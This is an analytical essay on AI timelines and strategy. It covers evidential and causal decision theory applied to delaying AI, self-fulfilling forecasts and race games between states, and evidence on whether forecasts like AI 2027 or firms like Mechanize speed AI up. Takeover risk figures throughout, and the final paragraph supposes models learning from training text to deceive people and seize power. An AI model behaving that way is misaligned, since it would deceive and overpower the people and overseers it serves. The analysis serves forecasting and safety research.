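Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* gives an example where the two give very different answers. In the late 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, without smoking causing the cancer. In Jeffrey's version, 30% of smokers have the bad form of the gene. Of these, 90% keep smoking and 20% get cancer. Of the other smokers, 50% keep smoking and 1% get cancer.

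On these figures, 9.3% of those who carry on get cancer, compared with 2.5% of those who quit. But if somebody made all of them quit, 6.7% would get cancer, exactly as many as if they had all carried on. Quitting is a sign of having the good gene, and it doesn't change the gene. (Fisher's hypothesis was wrong, since smoking does cause lung cancer.)

Technical difficulty could mislead someone planning for AI in the same way as the gene. In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor argue that if each improvement in AI is harder or more expensive to make, AI will arrive later and takeoff will be slower. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing AI research to far surpassing human ability. A slow takeoff gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI systems that people can still control. Late arrival is therefore evidence of a slow takeoff, but a government that delays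 AI doesn't make the remaining improvements harder, so this reason to expect a slower takeoff doesn't apply to the delay it causes.

They also argue that AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and greater chip production, and that the faster of these processes will probably be automated first. Later takeoffs would then rely more on the slower ones. This argument may not apply to a deliberate delay either. If developers stopped training larger models for eight years while chip factories kept expanding, they would resume with far more computing power, and takeoff might be faster than it would have been in 2027.

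Other effects of late arrival come simply from the passage of time, so a deliberate delay would bring them too. These include more accumulated knowledge, more years in which a war or pandemic could happen, and more time for China to catch up.

Judging a deliberate delay by futures in which AI is late for technical reasons can also make delay look worse than it is. MacAskill and Taylor note that current AI may be unusually safe, because its training on human writing gives it a deep understanding of human values. If AI is late because current methods fail, something less safe may replace them, whereas a deliberate delay could keep current methods in use. A delay that governments negotiated might also leave inspectors and agreements that would be useful during takeoff.

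In the government's example, the average chance of avoiding takeover across all futures with AI after 2027 is about 79% if it pursues neither programme. That average mostly reflects futures in which AI was difficult. Someone who used it would expect the delay programme, which moves 10 percentage points of probability to AI after 2027, to raise the chance of avoiding takeover by about 1.9 points. The true increase is 1.0 point, because the programme adds only late futures in which AI was easy, and takeover is avoided in 70% of those.

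The values calculated earlier from Forethought's estimates have the same weakness, because they depend on takeover being less likely if AI arrived in 2035 instead of 2027. If a deliberate delay left the chance of avoiding takeover at 60%, moving one point of probability to 2035 would be worth 60% less on Taylor's values, which is slightly less than the worth of cutting takeover risk in the 2027 scenario by one point. On MacAskill's values, the shift would be worth about half as much as before, but still more than the risk reduction. These figures may still be too high, because Taylor's value for 2035 partly reflects her view that a slower takeoff makes coups less likely.

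### What evidential and causal decision theorists would say

Jeffrey's formula treats an act that causes a state the same as an act that is merely a sign of it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains that Jeffrey originally wanted to handle states that depend on acts without using ideas about causation. His approach became known as evidential decision theory because it judges an act by how good the news of that act would be. Causal decision theorists count only what the act causes.

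The two theories disagree about Fisher's smoker. With Jeffrey's values for the outcomes, continuing to smoke is worse news than quitting by 1.8 units. But continuing would be better by 4.2 units for a smoker who knew they had the bad gene, and by 4.96 for one who knew they had the good gene. The causal theory that Jeffrey liked best, an earlier proposal by Skyrms, averages over the possible causal facts. On that theory, with a 30% chance of the bad gene, continuing is better by about 4.7 units. Jeffrey's own answer was that this smoker is finding out what the gene has already determined rather than making a decision.

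If K is a technical fact, a is the planner's act and v(a, K) is how good the outcome would be, the two theories score the act as follows:

- causal: Σ P(K) · v(a, K)
- evidential: Σ P(K | a) · v(a, K)

Causal and evidential decision theory both include the act's influence on the arrival date in v, so a planner using either theory can't treat the date as fixed when the plan could change it. Under both theories, delaying AI doesn't make it technically more difficult. A causal decision theorist can treat K as fixed because nobody can change it. An evidential decision theorist can do so only if the planner's choice also provides no evidence about K.

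People at AI companies who see rapid progress may be more likely to switch to work aimed at 2027, so a decision to switch might be evidence that AI research is easy to automate. But a researcher who knows what is prompting the switch can include that evidence in the forecast before deciding. The decision then adds no further evidence, so P(K | a) equals P(K) and the theories agree.

Evidential and causal decision theorists can still disagree when many people reason alike. Suppose a researcher's choice is strong evidence that a thousand similar researchers will make the same one, although it doesn't influence them. An evidential decision theorist would count the effect of all their choices on the arrival date, while a causal one would count only the researcher's own. If each researcher's work does the same small amount of good and harm, counting everyone's choices multiplies both totals by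 a thousand and the verdict stays the same. The verdict can change if the effects don't add up this way, for instance if a government would ignore one researcher's warning but start a crash programme after hearing a thousand.

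## How can a belief about AI make itself true?

If a thousand researchers give a government the same warning, many of them have probably read the same forecasts. The government's reaction can change the probability the forecasters were trying to estimate. When the forecasters update their figure, the government and everyone else have a new reason to react.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the scenario is an all-out race between two states to build advanced AI, and let p be its probability. Suppose also that everyone who matters believes the correct value of p. Then

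p = a + k·p

Here a is the chance of a race if nobody acted on the belief that one was coming. The number k measures how strongly people react to that belief. For each extra percentage point of belief, their actions raise the real probability by k points.

This example uses invented figures, a = 0.2 and k = 0.5. Forecasters first announce a 20% chance. Both governments hurry a little in response, which adds half of 20 points and raises the chance to 30%. When the forecasters announce 30%, the reaction adds 15 points to the original 20% instead of 10, and the chance rises to 35%. The next two rounds bring it to 37.5% and 38.75%. The steps keep halving, and the probability settles at 40%, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

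In general the settled value is a/(1 − k), and the factor 1/(1 − k) is the multiplier. When k = 0.5, the multiplier is 2. Anything that directly adds one percentage point to the chance of a race, such as a border crisis, then ends up adding two, because people react to the first point and then to each other's reactions. This makes the break-even rule stricter, since the research team's year of work now breaks even at a direct push of 0.015 percentage points instead of 0.03.

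| k | Multiplier | Settled probability (a = 20%) | Part that comes from belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | none |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 26.7% | 6.7 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.75 | 4 | 80% | 60 points |
| 0.79 | 4.76 | 95.2% | 75.2 points |

As k nears 1, the multiplier grows without limit, but a probability can't exceed 100%, which the formula already reaches here at k = 0.8. The real response must therefore flatten out somewhere, so the straight line works only for weak or moderate feedback. It still shows why strong feedback makes forecasting hard. Underestimating k by 0.05 makes the forecast about 4 points too low if k is really 0.55, but about 13 points too low if k is really 0.75.

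If people respond to the forecast by trying to prevent a race, k is negative and the forecast is self-defeating. With k = −0.5, the chance settles at about 13%, and an action that directly changes the chance by one percentage point ends up changing it by two thirds of a point.

Changing belief alone works differently, because the effect lasts only as long as the exaggeration does. If an alarming essay raises everyone's estimate by one point and changes nothing else, the real chance rises by half a point, but that increase shrinks to a quarter of a point and then fades as people correct their estimates. Suppose instead that people always believe a figure 10 points above the truth. The chance of a race then settles at 50%, while they believe it is 60%. If nobody had acted on the exaggeration, the chance would have stayed at 40%, and their 60% estimate would have been 20 points too high instead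 of 10.

The 40% forecast in the main example is correct, because if the same situation arose many times, about 40% of cases would end in a race. But the chance would have been 20% if nobody had reacted to the forecast, so belief produced half of it. In this model, belief's share always equals k. Forecasters could have an equally perfect track record in a world where a is 0.4 and nobody reacts to forecasts, so we can't tell the two worlds apart from their record. The difference matters to planners because persuading governments to react less would halve the chance of a race in the first world but have no effect in the second.

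Measuring k is difficult even when forecasts are public and change daily. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) looks at prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. News usually moves the price and also affects people directly, so to isolate the price's effect, researchers would need something that moved the price without changing anything else, or statistical methods that the field doesn't have yet. The paper suggests that a forecast is more likely to fulfil itself if people have no rival signal to coordinate on, such as polls or an expert consensus. It also suggests that an election forecast is more likely to defeat itself if the favourite's supporters think the result is certain and don't vote, or if it motivates the other side. AI forecasters disagree widely, so the feedback from any one forecast may be fairly weak, unless a government or investor listens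 mostly to one camp.

### Forecasts that stay true after people hear them

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and make it wrong. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election forecasts both showed that a public prediction could allow for its own effect and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can affect events, from private ones, which can't.

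R(P) is the probability that results when forecasters announce P, so the announcement is correct if R(P) = P. A 2023 survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, also titled *Performative Prediction*, illustrates Simon's argument with a drawing. In a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting one up the side, the two are equal on the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal, and at that point the forecast is correct after everyone has heard it. In the linear model, R(P) = a + k·P, and the line meets the diagonal at 40%.

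The argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that they would need to know how people form expectations and how much those people will believe the forecast. If people react half as strongly as the forecasters expect, k is 0.25, and announcing 40% produces a 30% chance of a race. The correct announcement would have been about 27%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a more complex model, of a whole economy under uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version.

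There may be no forecast that makes itself true if a small change in the forecast can make the event's probability jump. Such jumps can happen because people often act only when a forecast crosses some threshold. School counsellors, for instance, give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a small example. When the forecast is 50% or lower, the event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast. When the forecast is above 50%, the event is one point less likely. A forecast of 50% therefore produces a probability of 51%, and a forecast of 51% produces 50%. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a figure just above it will be right on average.

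Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find such a randomised forecast efficiently, however abruptly people react, as long as outcomes stay within a fixed range. The method relies on making many forecasts and observing the outcome of each. A bank can do this with loans, but forecasters can't observe many races to build advanced AI.

A curved line can also cross the diagonal more than once, so that any of several forecasts would come true if announced. Palacio-Vera attributes this to "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam. If nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because the announcement determines what people do. Governments are trackers if they would build advanced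 AI only when they expected their rivals to.

### When the accurate forecast is the worst one

A forecast that is still accurate after people react to it is performatively stable, but it may not be performatively optimal, meaning that it has the smallest average error after they react. The 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* includes an example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the score a model gives it. If μ is the best setting for the model without feedback and ε is the strength of the feedback, the stable setting is μ/(1 − ε), which has the same form as the multiplier, while the optimal setting is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the two are 0.125 and about 0.167. The optimal setting exaggerates, which lowers the average error by making the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning.

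The race model can be much worse than the coin, for example if a = 0.1 and k = 0.8 instead. Here each forecast's score is the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a race and 0 for no race.

| Forecast announced | Resulting chance of a race | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast is accurate, yet it has the largest error of any forecast from 0% to 100% and is no more informative than calling a coin toss. Perdomo proves that this can happen even to a forecast that passes every reasonable test of accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that forecasters can arrive at such a forecast just by updating. In one of the paper's examples, repeated retraining stops settling when feedback reaches a certain strength. Between half that strength and the full strength,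 it settles on the worst available model. This range corresponds to k between 0.5 and 1 in the race model.

Forecasters have reason not to announce 0%, since that would be 10 points too low and governments that found out would stop listening. The table also shows that a scoring rule can't be used to choose between 0% and 100%, because they get the same score even though announcing 100% makes a race nine times as likely. Someone has to decide separately which outcome is better. If forecasters want fewer races without misleading anybody, they can keep the forecast honest and try to lower k by changing how people react to it. Lowering k from 0.8 to 0.5 would bring the accurate forecast down from 50% to 20%.

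### Katja Grace's three games

So far, k has been a made-up number. Game theory can explain where it comes from, because it shows when one side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) compares three games in which two players each decide whether to build AI. She was answering the argument that the US can't slow down because someone less careful would build it first.

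In the arms race, building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In the suicide race, any building destroys everything, so both players lose 10 and each builder also loses the cost of building. In the third game there is a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds. If the players survive, a lone builder takes 10 from the other, as in the arms race. The payoffs to one player, which follow from these rules, are:

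| | Arms race | Suicide race | Mixed game (50% doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| You build, rival doesn't | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Rival builds, you don't | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Your best choice is to build in the arms race and to refuse in the suicide race, no matter what the rival does. Your beliefs about the rival therefore don't affect your best choice in either game, so k is zero. In the mixed game, your best choice is to do what the rival does. If the rival builds, you lose 6 by building and 10 by holding back. If the rival holds back, you lose 1 by building and nothing by holding back.

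Let q be the chance you give the rival of building. Building is worth −6q − (1 − q) = −1 − 5q and holding back is worth −10q, so building is better when q is above 20%. If both players put the chance at 19%, neither builds, and if both put it at 21%, both do. Each belief points the right way, though the players lose nothing in the first case and 6 each in the second. Raising the shared belief from 19% to 21% turns no race into a certain race, which is a far stronger reaction than a straight line with k below 1 allows.

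Which outcomes are stable depends on the chance of doom, d. Building alone is worth 9 − 20d, so "neither builds" is stable when d is at least 45%. If both build, each gets −1 − 10d, while holding back when the rival builds gets −10, so "both build" is stable when d is at most 90%. Between 45% and 90%, both outcomes are stable, and building is the better choice only if the rival's chance of building exceeds 2 − 0.9/d.

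| Chance of doom | Build if the rival's chance of building is above |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 100% |

A player who has no idea whether the rival will build, and so puts the chance at 50%, should build if the chance of doom is below 60%.

Grace says that she made up the parameters used here, and that the loss from human extinction isn't ten times the cost of the research. If doom is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, "neither builds" is stable when the chance of doom is about 8% or higher. At a 50% chance of doom, building is then the better choice only if you are more than 92% sure that the rival will build.

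Surprisingly, the upper limit stays at 90% even then. If the rival is going to build anyway, both sides face the same chance of doom whatever you do, so how bad doom would be doesn't affect which choice is better for you. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a fuller model and concludes that both sides will race however large the catastrophe would be.

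In Grace's game, the cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to build and a second project adds no danger. The second condition is doubtful. If each project has an independent chance of causing doom, and doom means a loss of 100 units, "both build" is stable only up to about a 9% chance of doom per project, instead of 90%. You would then often do better to hold back even if you were certain the rival would build.

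Grace also wrote a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety work helps the other side. In one of her settings, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and a side that puts all its effort into safety cannot finish first. That side's best choice is still to work only on safety, because half of that work carries over to the rival, and a fairly safe win for the rival is better than an unsafe win for itself. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, but this one shows that even a correct belief that the rival is racing isn't necessarily a reason to race.

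This also means that an observer who sees both sides building fast can't tell from that which game they are in. They may be in an arms race, where changing their beliefs about each other wouldn't help. They may be in the mixed game and stuck in its worse outcome, or one of them may have misjudged what is good for it.

### What formal race models add

Researchers have used more detailed models to study which conditions make a race likely and how dangerous it would be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams that each choose once how much safety to give up for speed. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a team that cuts safety is more likely to win, but it also encourages the others to cut theirs. The risk of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. That risk tends to be higher when there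 are more teams and when teams know how far their rivals have got, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much caution it must give up to get ahead.

A false report that a rival is close has the same effect on the teams' choices as a true one. But the model exaggerates the temptation to race, because it gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. If a team hates its rivals enough to value losing to them at zero too, disaster is no worse for it than defeat. The team might choose quite differently if extinction counted as worse.

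The finding about information may not hold when the race goes on for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms race perpetually if the risk is low, but a high risk rules this out. They find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when they can't see each other's capabilities. Firms that choose only once can use information about a rival only to overtake it, but firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that the rival hasn't sped ahead. So whether openness slows a race probably depends on whether anyone still has time to respond to what they learn.

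*To regulate or not* (Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies how the time needed to reach AI supremacy affects a race between teams. Teams must complete a set number of development rounds, and in each round they can pay for safety or skip it and go faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains that the chance of a disaster rises each time the eventual winner skips safety, and that teams also earn something from the AI market during the race. When supremacy is only a few rounds away, teams that ignore safety win and society is worse off. When it is far away, the final prize is spread over many rounds and matters less compared with what teams earn in each round. Society would then sometimes gain from more risk-taking, so rules that help in a short race can do harm in a long one.

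In this model, persuading developers that supremacy is close could be enough to make them skip safety, which would bring supremacy closer. But the teams in the model know how many rounds remain, and nobody knows that about AI. In the basic version, a disaster also harms only the unsafe team, whereas an AI takeover would harm everyone. Han and his co-authors report that their results still hold when the setbacks are collective.

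*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, contains the model that deals most directly with restraint. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In the model, two states each choose between racing, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, and pausing to make their AI completely safe. A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version, losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 0, and losing control of the AI is worth −C to both sides.

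If the two states are equally capable and technological uncertainty is low, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply that both race when C is below about 1.6 and both pause when C is above about 8.9. Between these limits, each state does whatever it expects the other to do, as in Grace's mixed game. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a pause becomes easier to justify and the states' expectations of each other matter over a narrower range.

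When one state has a large lead, no value of C gives two stable outcomes. For example, if one state would have an 88% chance of winning when both made the same choice, both race if C is below about 1.4 and both pause if it is above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. On the harshest, low-uncertainty figures, there are two stable outcomes only if the leader's chance of winning is below about 79%. A belief that the other side will race is therefore most likely to fulfil itself when the two sides are close, or perhaps when they think they are.

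The paper assumes that even if both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, without any risk. That is very generous, since a real moratorium might produce neither superintelligence nor perfect safety. The model also has only two players, who choose once, and the race ends when the first of them succeeds. The authors list these last three limits and expect that more players would leave less room for a pause.

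They also treat C as an objective cost that both states know, and suggest that later models should let each state have its own beliefs about it. Those beliefs could decide the outcome. Suppose two equally capable states both put C at 5, so each would pause if it trusted the other to. If one wrongly thinks the other puts C at 1, it will expect the other to race regardless, so its own best choice is to race. The other state will see this and race too. That would be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense, because the belief that the other state was bound to race was false until the first state acted on it.

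## Do short-timeline forecasts bring advanced AI sooner?

Beliefs about timing, like beliefs about rivals, can affect whether they come true. If investors, engineers and officials hear that AI able to transform the world is two years away, some may invest, change jobs or relax rules, any of which could bring the date forward. People who worry about this think the feedback number k is above zero for short timelines.

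In a convincing case, the behaviour would come after the forecast, the people involved would give the forecast as a reason, and nothing else would explain what they did equally well. Few known cases meet all three conditions.

### *AI 2027* and its readers

The best-known short-timeline forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. In the scenario, a US company automates AI research during 2027, and the story then splits into a "Race" ending and a "Slowdown" ending. *AI 2027*'s summary predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did.

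Some of the audience for *AI 2027* could plausibly speed up AI development. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project, reports that within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the website and team members had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI.

The group didn't want the scenario to come true. In a footnote, they acknowledge that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and add, "We emphatically are not doing this". On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called the scenario "just one of many possible futures", though the one that seemed most likely to his team. Their forecast could still help bring the scenario about, just as Merton's depositors ruined their bank without intending to.

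The title may also have led readers to take 2027 as the forecast and expect AI earlier than the forecasters did. In the follow-up post, the team explains that its median date is later than the date in the story. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have an independent 30% chance of slowing AI down. Each is unlikely, so none appears in the most likely story, but there is a 66% chance that at least one happens. In the feedback model, readers' exaggerated expectations have a lasting effect if they persist.

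eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reports a concern that the scenario's dramatic timelines could encourage fatalism, or reckless acceleration to win. Other critics complained that the scenario's assumptions would be very valuable to OpenAI if investors believed them. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), admired the scenario and told many people to read it, but he thought that only the Race ending was realistic and that the Slowdown ending relied on "wildly optimistic miracles". A reader who agreed with him might well see little point in holding back on AI development.

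The most powerful known reader of Kokotajlo's paper is the US vice-president, JD Vance. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), and interviewed Vance six days later in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might carry on.

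Some critics took this as proof that the scenario had backfired, because Vance thought first of the race. Others were encouraged that a vice-president would even consider a pause. The scenario can't explain his dislike of regulation, because Fortune (2025) described him as a vocal critic of European technology rules in February 2025, two months before it came out. *AI 2027* may have strengthened his views or given him a new worry, but there is no good evidence that it caused any government to ease its rules.

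### Investment and revenue

Anton Leicht, a critic quoted in the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, describes companies and governments as "taking a gamble on AI predictions", companies by investing and governments by regulating lightly. He thinks the investment will stop unless AI products succeed quickly. The team replied that AI companies already had "investors beating at their doors", and pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion that had never made a product. That valuation suggests that investors were investing on the basis of beliefs about the future. But the start-up had already reached it when the team replied, within weeks of publishing *AI 2027*, so the scenario is unlikely to have caused it.

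Leopold Aschenbrenner is a clearer example, since he published his own forecast in 2024 and then started an investment fund because of it. But a fund that buys shares from other investors gives the companies no money directly, so the effect on AI development could be small.

Executives often justify their AI spending by citing the danger of investing too little. Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that this risk was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. His argument didn't depend on short timelines, because he said Alphabet could use the infrastructure for other things if AI demand disappointed. Timing did matter to the argument Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made in September 2025. He said that Meta would be badly placed if superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years and the company had built for five, and he considered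 that a worse mistake than misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars.

Zuckerberg's argument is a commercial form of leverage weighting. It works even if three years isn't the most likely date, as long as being unprepared for that date would be very costly. Meta then builds for the early date, and the extra computing power makes that date more likely. However, he didn't credit any published forecast, and Meta has other reasons to build data centres, since its rivals are all building them.

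Revenue growth is the main rival explanation for AI investment. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, up 77% from 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In August 2026 The Business Times put it above $40 billion, and Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion. Companies with sales growing this fast would want more data centres whatever they thought about superintelligence.

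Today's sales can't explain all of the spending. The two companies' combined revenue is only about a seventh of what the four giants planned to spend, although the giants also earn money from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud computing. Much of the spending therefore probably depends on expectations. But a company that expects customers to keep buying more for a decade would follow the same building programme as one that expects full automation of AI research by 2027.

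By January 2026, eWeek reported, Kokotajlo and his collaborators had pushed back their forecasts for autonomous AI research to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to around 2034. If investors followed these forecasts closely, spending plans should have shrunk, but they grew enormously. This is only weak evidence that investors don't follow the forecasts closely, because companies plan data centres years ahead and investors who had heard of *AI 2027* may never have heard about the revision.

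### Mechanize

Forecasters can also speed up AI by building it. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and left in April 2025 to found Mechanize. Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch in 2022, announced that Mechanize's aim was the "full automation of all work" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). The announcement drew anger, some of it from people worried about AI risk, who had thought Epoch was on their side.

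Mechanize contributes directly to AI development by building simulated workplaces, called reinforcement learning environments, and selling them to the leading AI companies. Each environment gives a model a job, such as adding a feature or debugging an application, and grades the result. The AI company uses the grades to train the model. Mechanize is starting with software engineering, which is also where automation starts in *AI 2027*.

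The founders openly wanted to speed things up. Their launch announcement described enormous economic growth and promised "to realize this potential as soon as possible". But they didn't hold short timelines. Besiroglu and Erdil expected the largest changes to take decades, and the founders thought many people exaggerated the risks of AI. Someone who expects the benefits to be huge and far away has good reason to hurry them. Mechanize therefore shows that people who forecast AI may go on to accelerate it, but it is poor evidence that short-timeline forecasts bring advanced AI sooner.

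Six months after the launch, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defended their work in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, regardless of who is trying to build them. For example, Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. The founders estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They conclude that AI able to replace human workers is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

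This is an argument from replaceability, the claim that if one actor holds back, another will do the same thing at about the same time. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. The founders concede that regulation can delay a technology, and they count human cloning as a case of restraint so far, though only over a single generation. If a technology is inevitable but could arrive decades earlier or later, a planner who cares about the date still has a lot to influence.

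Strong replaceability would also mean that Mechanize hardly speeds anything up. Its founders end the essay by asking engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable", so they presumably think the company makes some difference. The essay is also the clearest example of a belief about AI's future being used to recruit people, although nobody has shown how many engineers it persuaded or what they would have worked on otherwise.

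The market evidence is mixed. Mechanize has competitors, including Fleet, which copies popular applications such as Salesforce and Excel so that models can practise using them. Investors valued Fleet at $750 million, as Palazzolo reported in *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data*. AI companies could therefore have bought training environments from companies other than Mechanize.

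Google, however, was willing to pay a lot for this team. In August 2026 it was discussing a deal worth around $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That was about three times the whole company's $500 million valuation in April, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). By September Google had completed the deal and Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), from the Chinese site 新浪网. The price suggests Google didn't think it could easily get the same thing elsewhere. But Google wanted to catch up in AI coding, and helping one company catch up can be worth billions to that company without making the most advanced AI arrive much sooner.

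Mechanize is also much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose founders likewise acted on beliefs about where AI was heading.

### Charts as targets

An industry can turn a published trend into a schedule. Moore's law began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. Chip makers later wrote the expected pace into shared industry roadmaps, so each supplier knew what the others would need and when.

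The nearest equivalent in AI is a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It shows each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The chart influences forecasts. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a new version of METR's data.

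AI companies use the chart as well. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), says that the length of task AI can handle doubles roughly every four months, and that if this continues, in 2027 AI could do work that takes a person weeks. This is an extrapolation, not a target. To show that the chart had become a target, we would need something like an internal plan to reach a certain time horizon by a certain date, with staff or computing power moved to meet it.

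AI companies also need a shared schedule less than chip makers do, because chip makers depend on many suppliers' machines working together. AI companies would try to build models that can handle longer tasks even without the chart, because customers pay for them. If the chart does change their behaviour, it may partly lead them to train on tasks like METR's, which would improve models' results on the chart faster than their usefulness in real work.

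OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail completely, eWeek reports. This was six months after *AI 2027* came out, and its team had already spoken at OpenAI, so the forecast could have influenced the goal. But Altman didn't say that a forecast had inspired it, and the influence could easily have run the other way. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and a forecaster who knows what a company is trying to build will naturally predict something similar.

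### Effects in the other direction

Short timelines could slow AI down by raising interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. In the standard model of economic growth,

r = ρ + θ·g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 5% a year, the interest rate rises by three percentage points. With a rise from 3% to 6%, a data centre's income of $100 million in five years' time is worth $75 million today instead of $86 million.

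This probably wouldn't slow AI much. The belief that raises the interest rate also raises the income that investors expect from AI, so they might cut spending on houses and ordinary factories rather than on AI. The effect also requires a large share of the world's savers to expect rapid growth, which is far more people than read a few forecasts.

Forecasters can also lose credibility. When the *AI 2027* team moved its dates back, eWeek called this "backpedaling" and noted that the neuroscientist Gary Marcus had dismissed the more dire scenarios as speculative fiction. A missed date could make investors more cautious, which would slow AI, but it could also make officials ignore later safety warnings and prepare less.

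Warnings can also persuade people to be careful. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group used its forecast to argue for a verified international slowdown, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). The same forecast can have a positive k among investors and a negative k among regulators.

### Stories about AI in training data

Published scenarios may also affect AI systems directly, because companies train language models on text from the internet. If most of the training text about AI describes it deceiving people and seizing power, a model playing the part of an AI assistant might learn to behave that way. Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. Because it would change how AI behaves rather than when it arrives, it is part of the in-scenario effect of publishing for someone whose scenarios are arrival dates.

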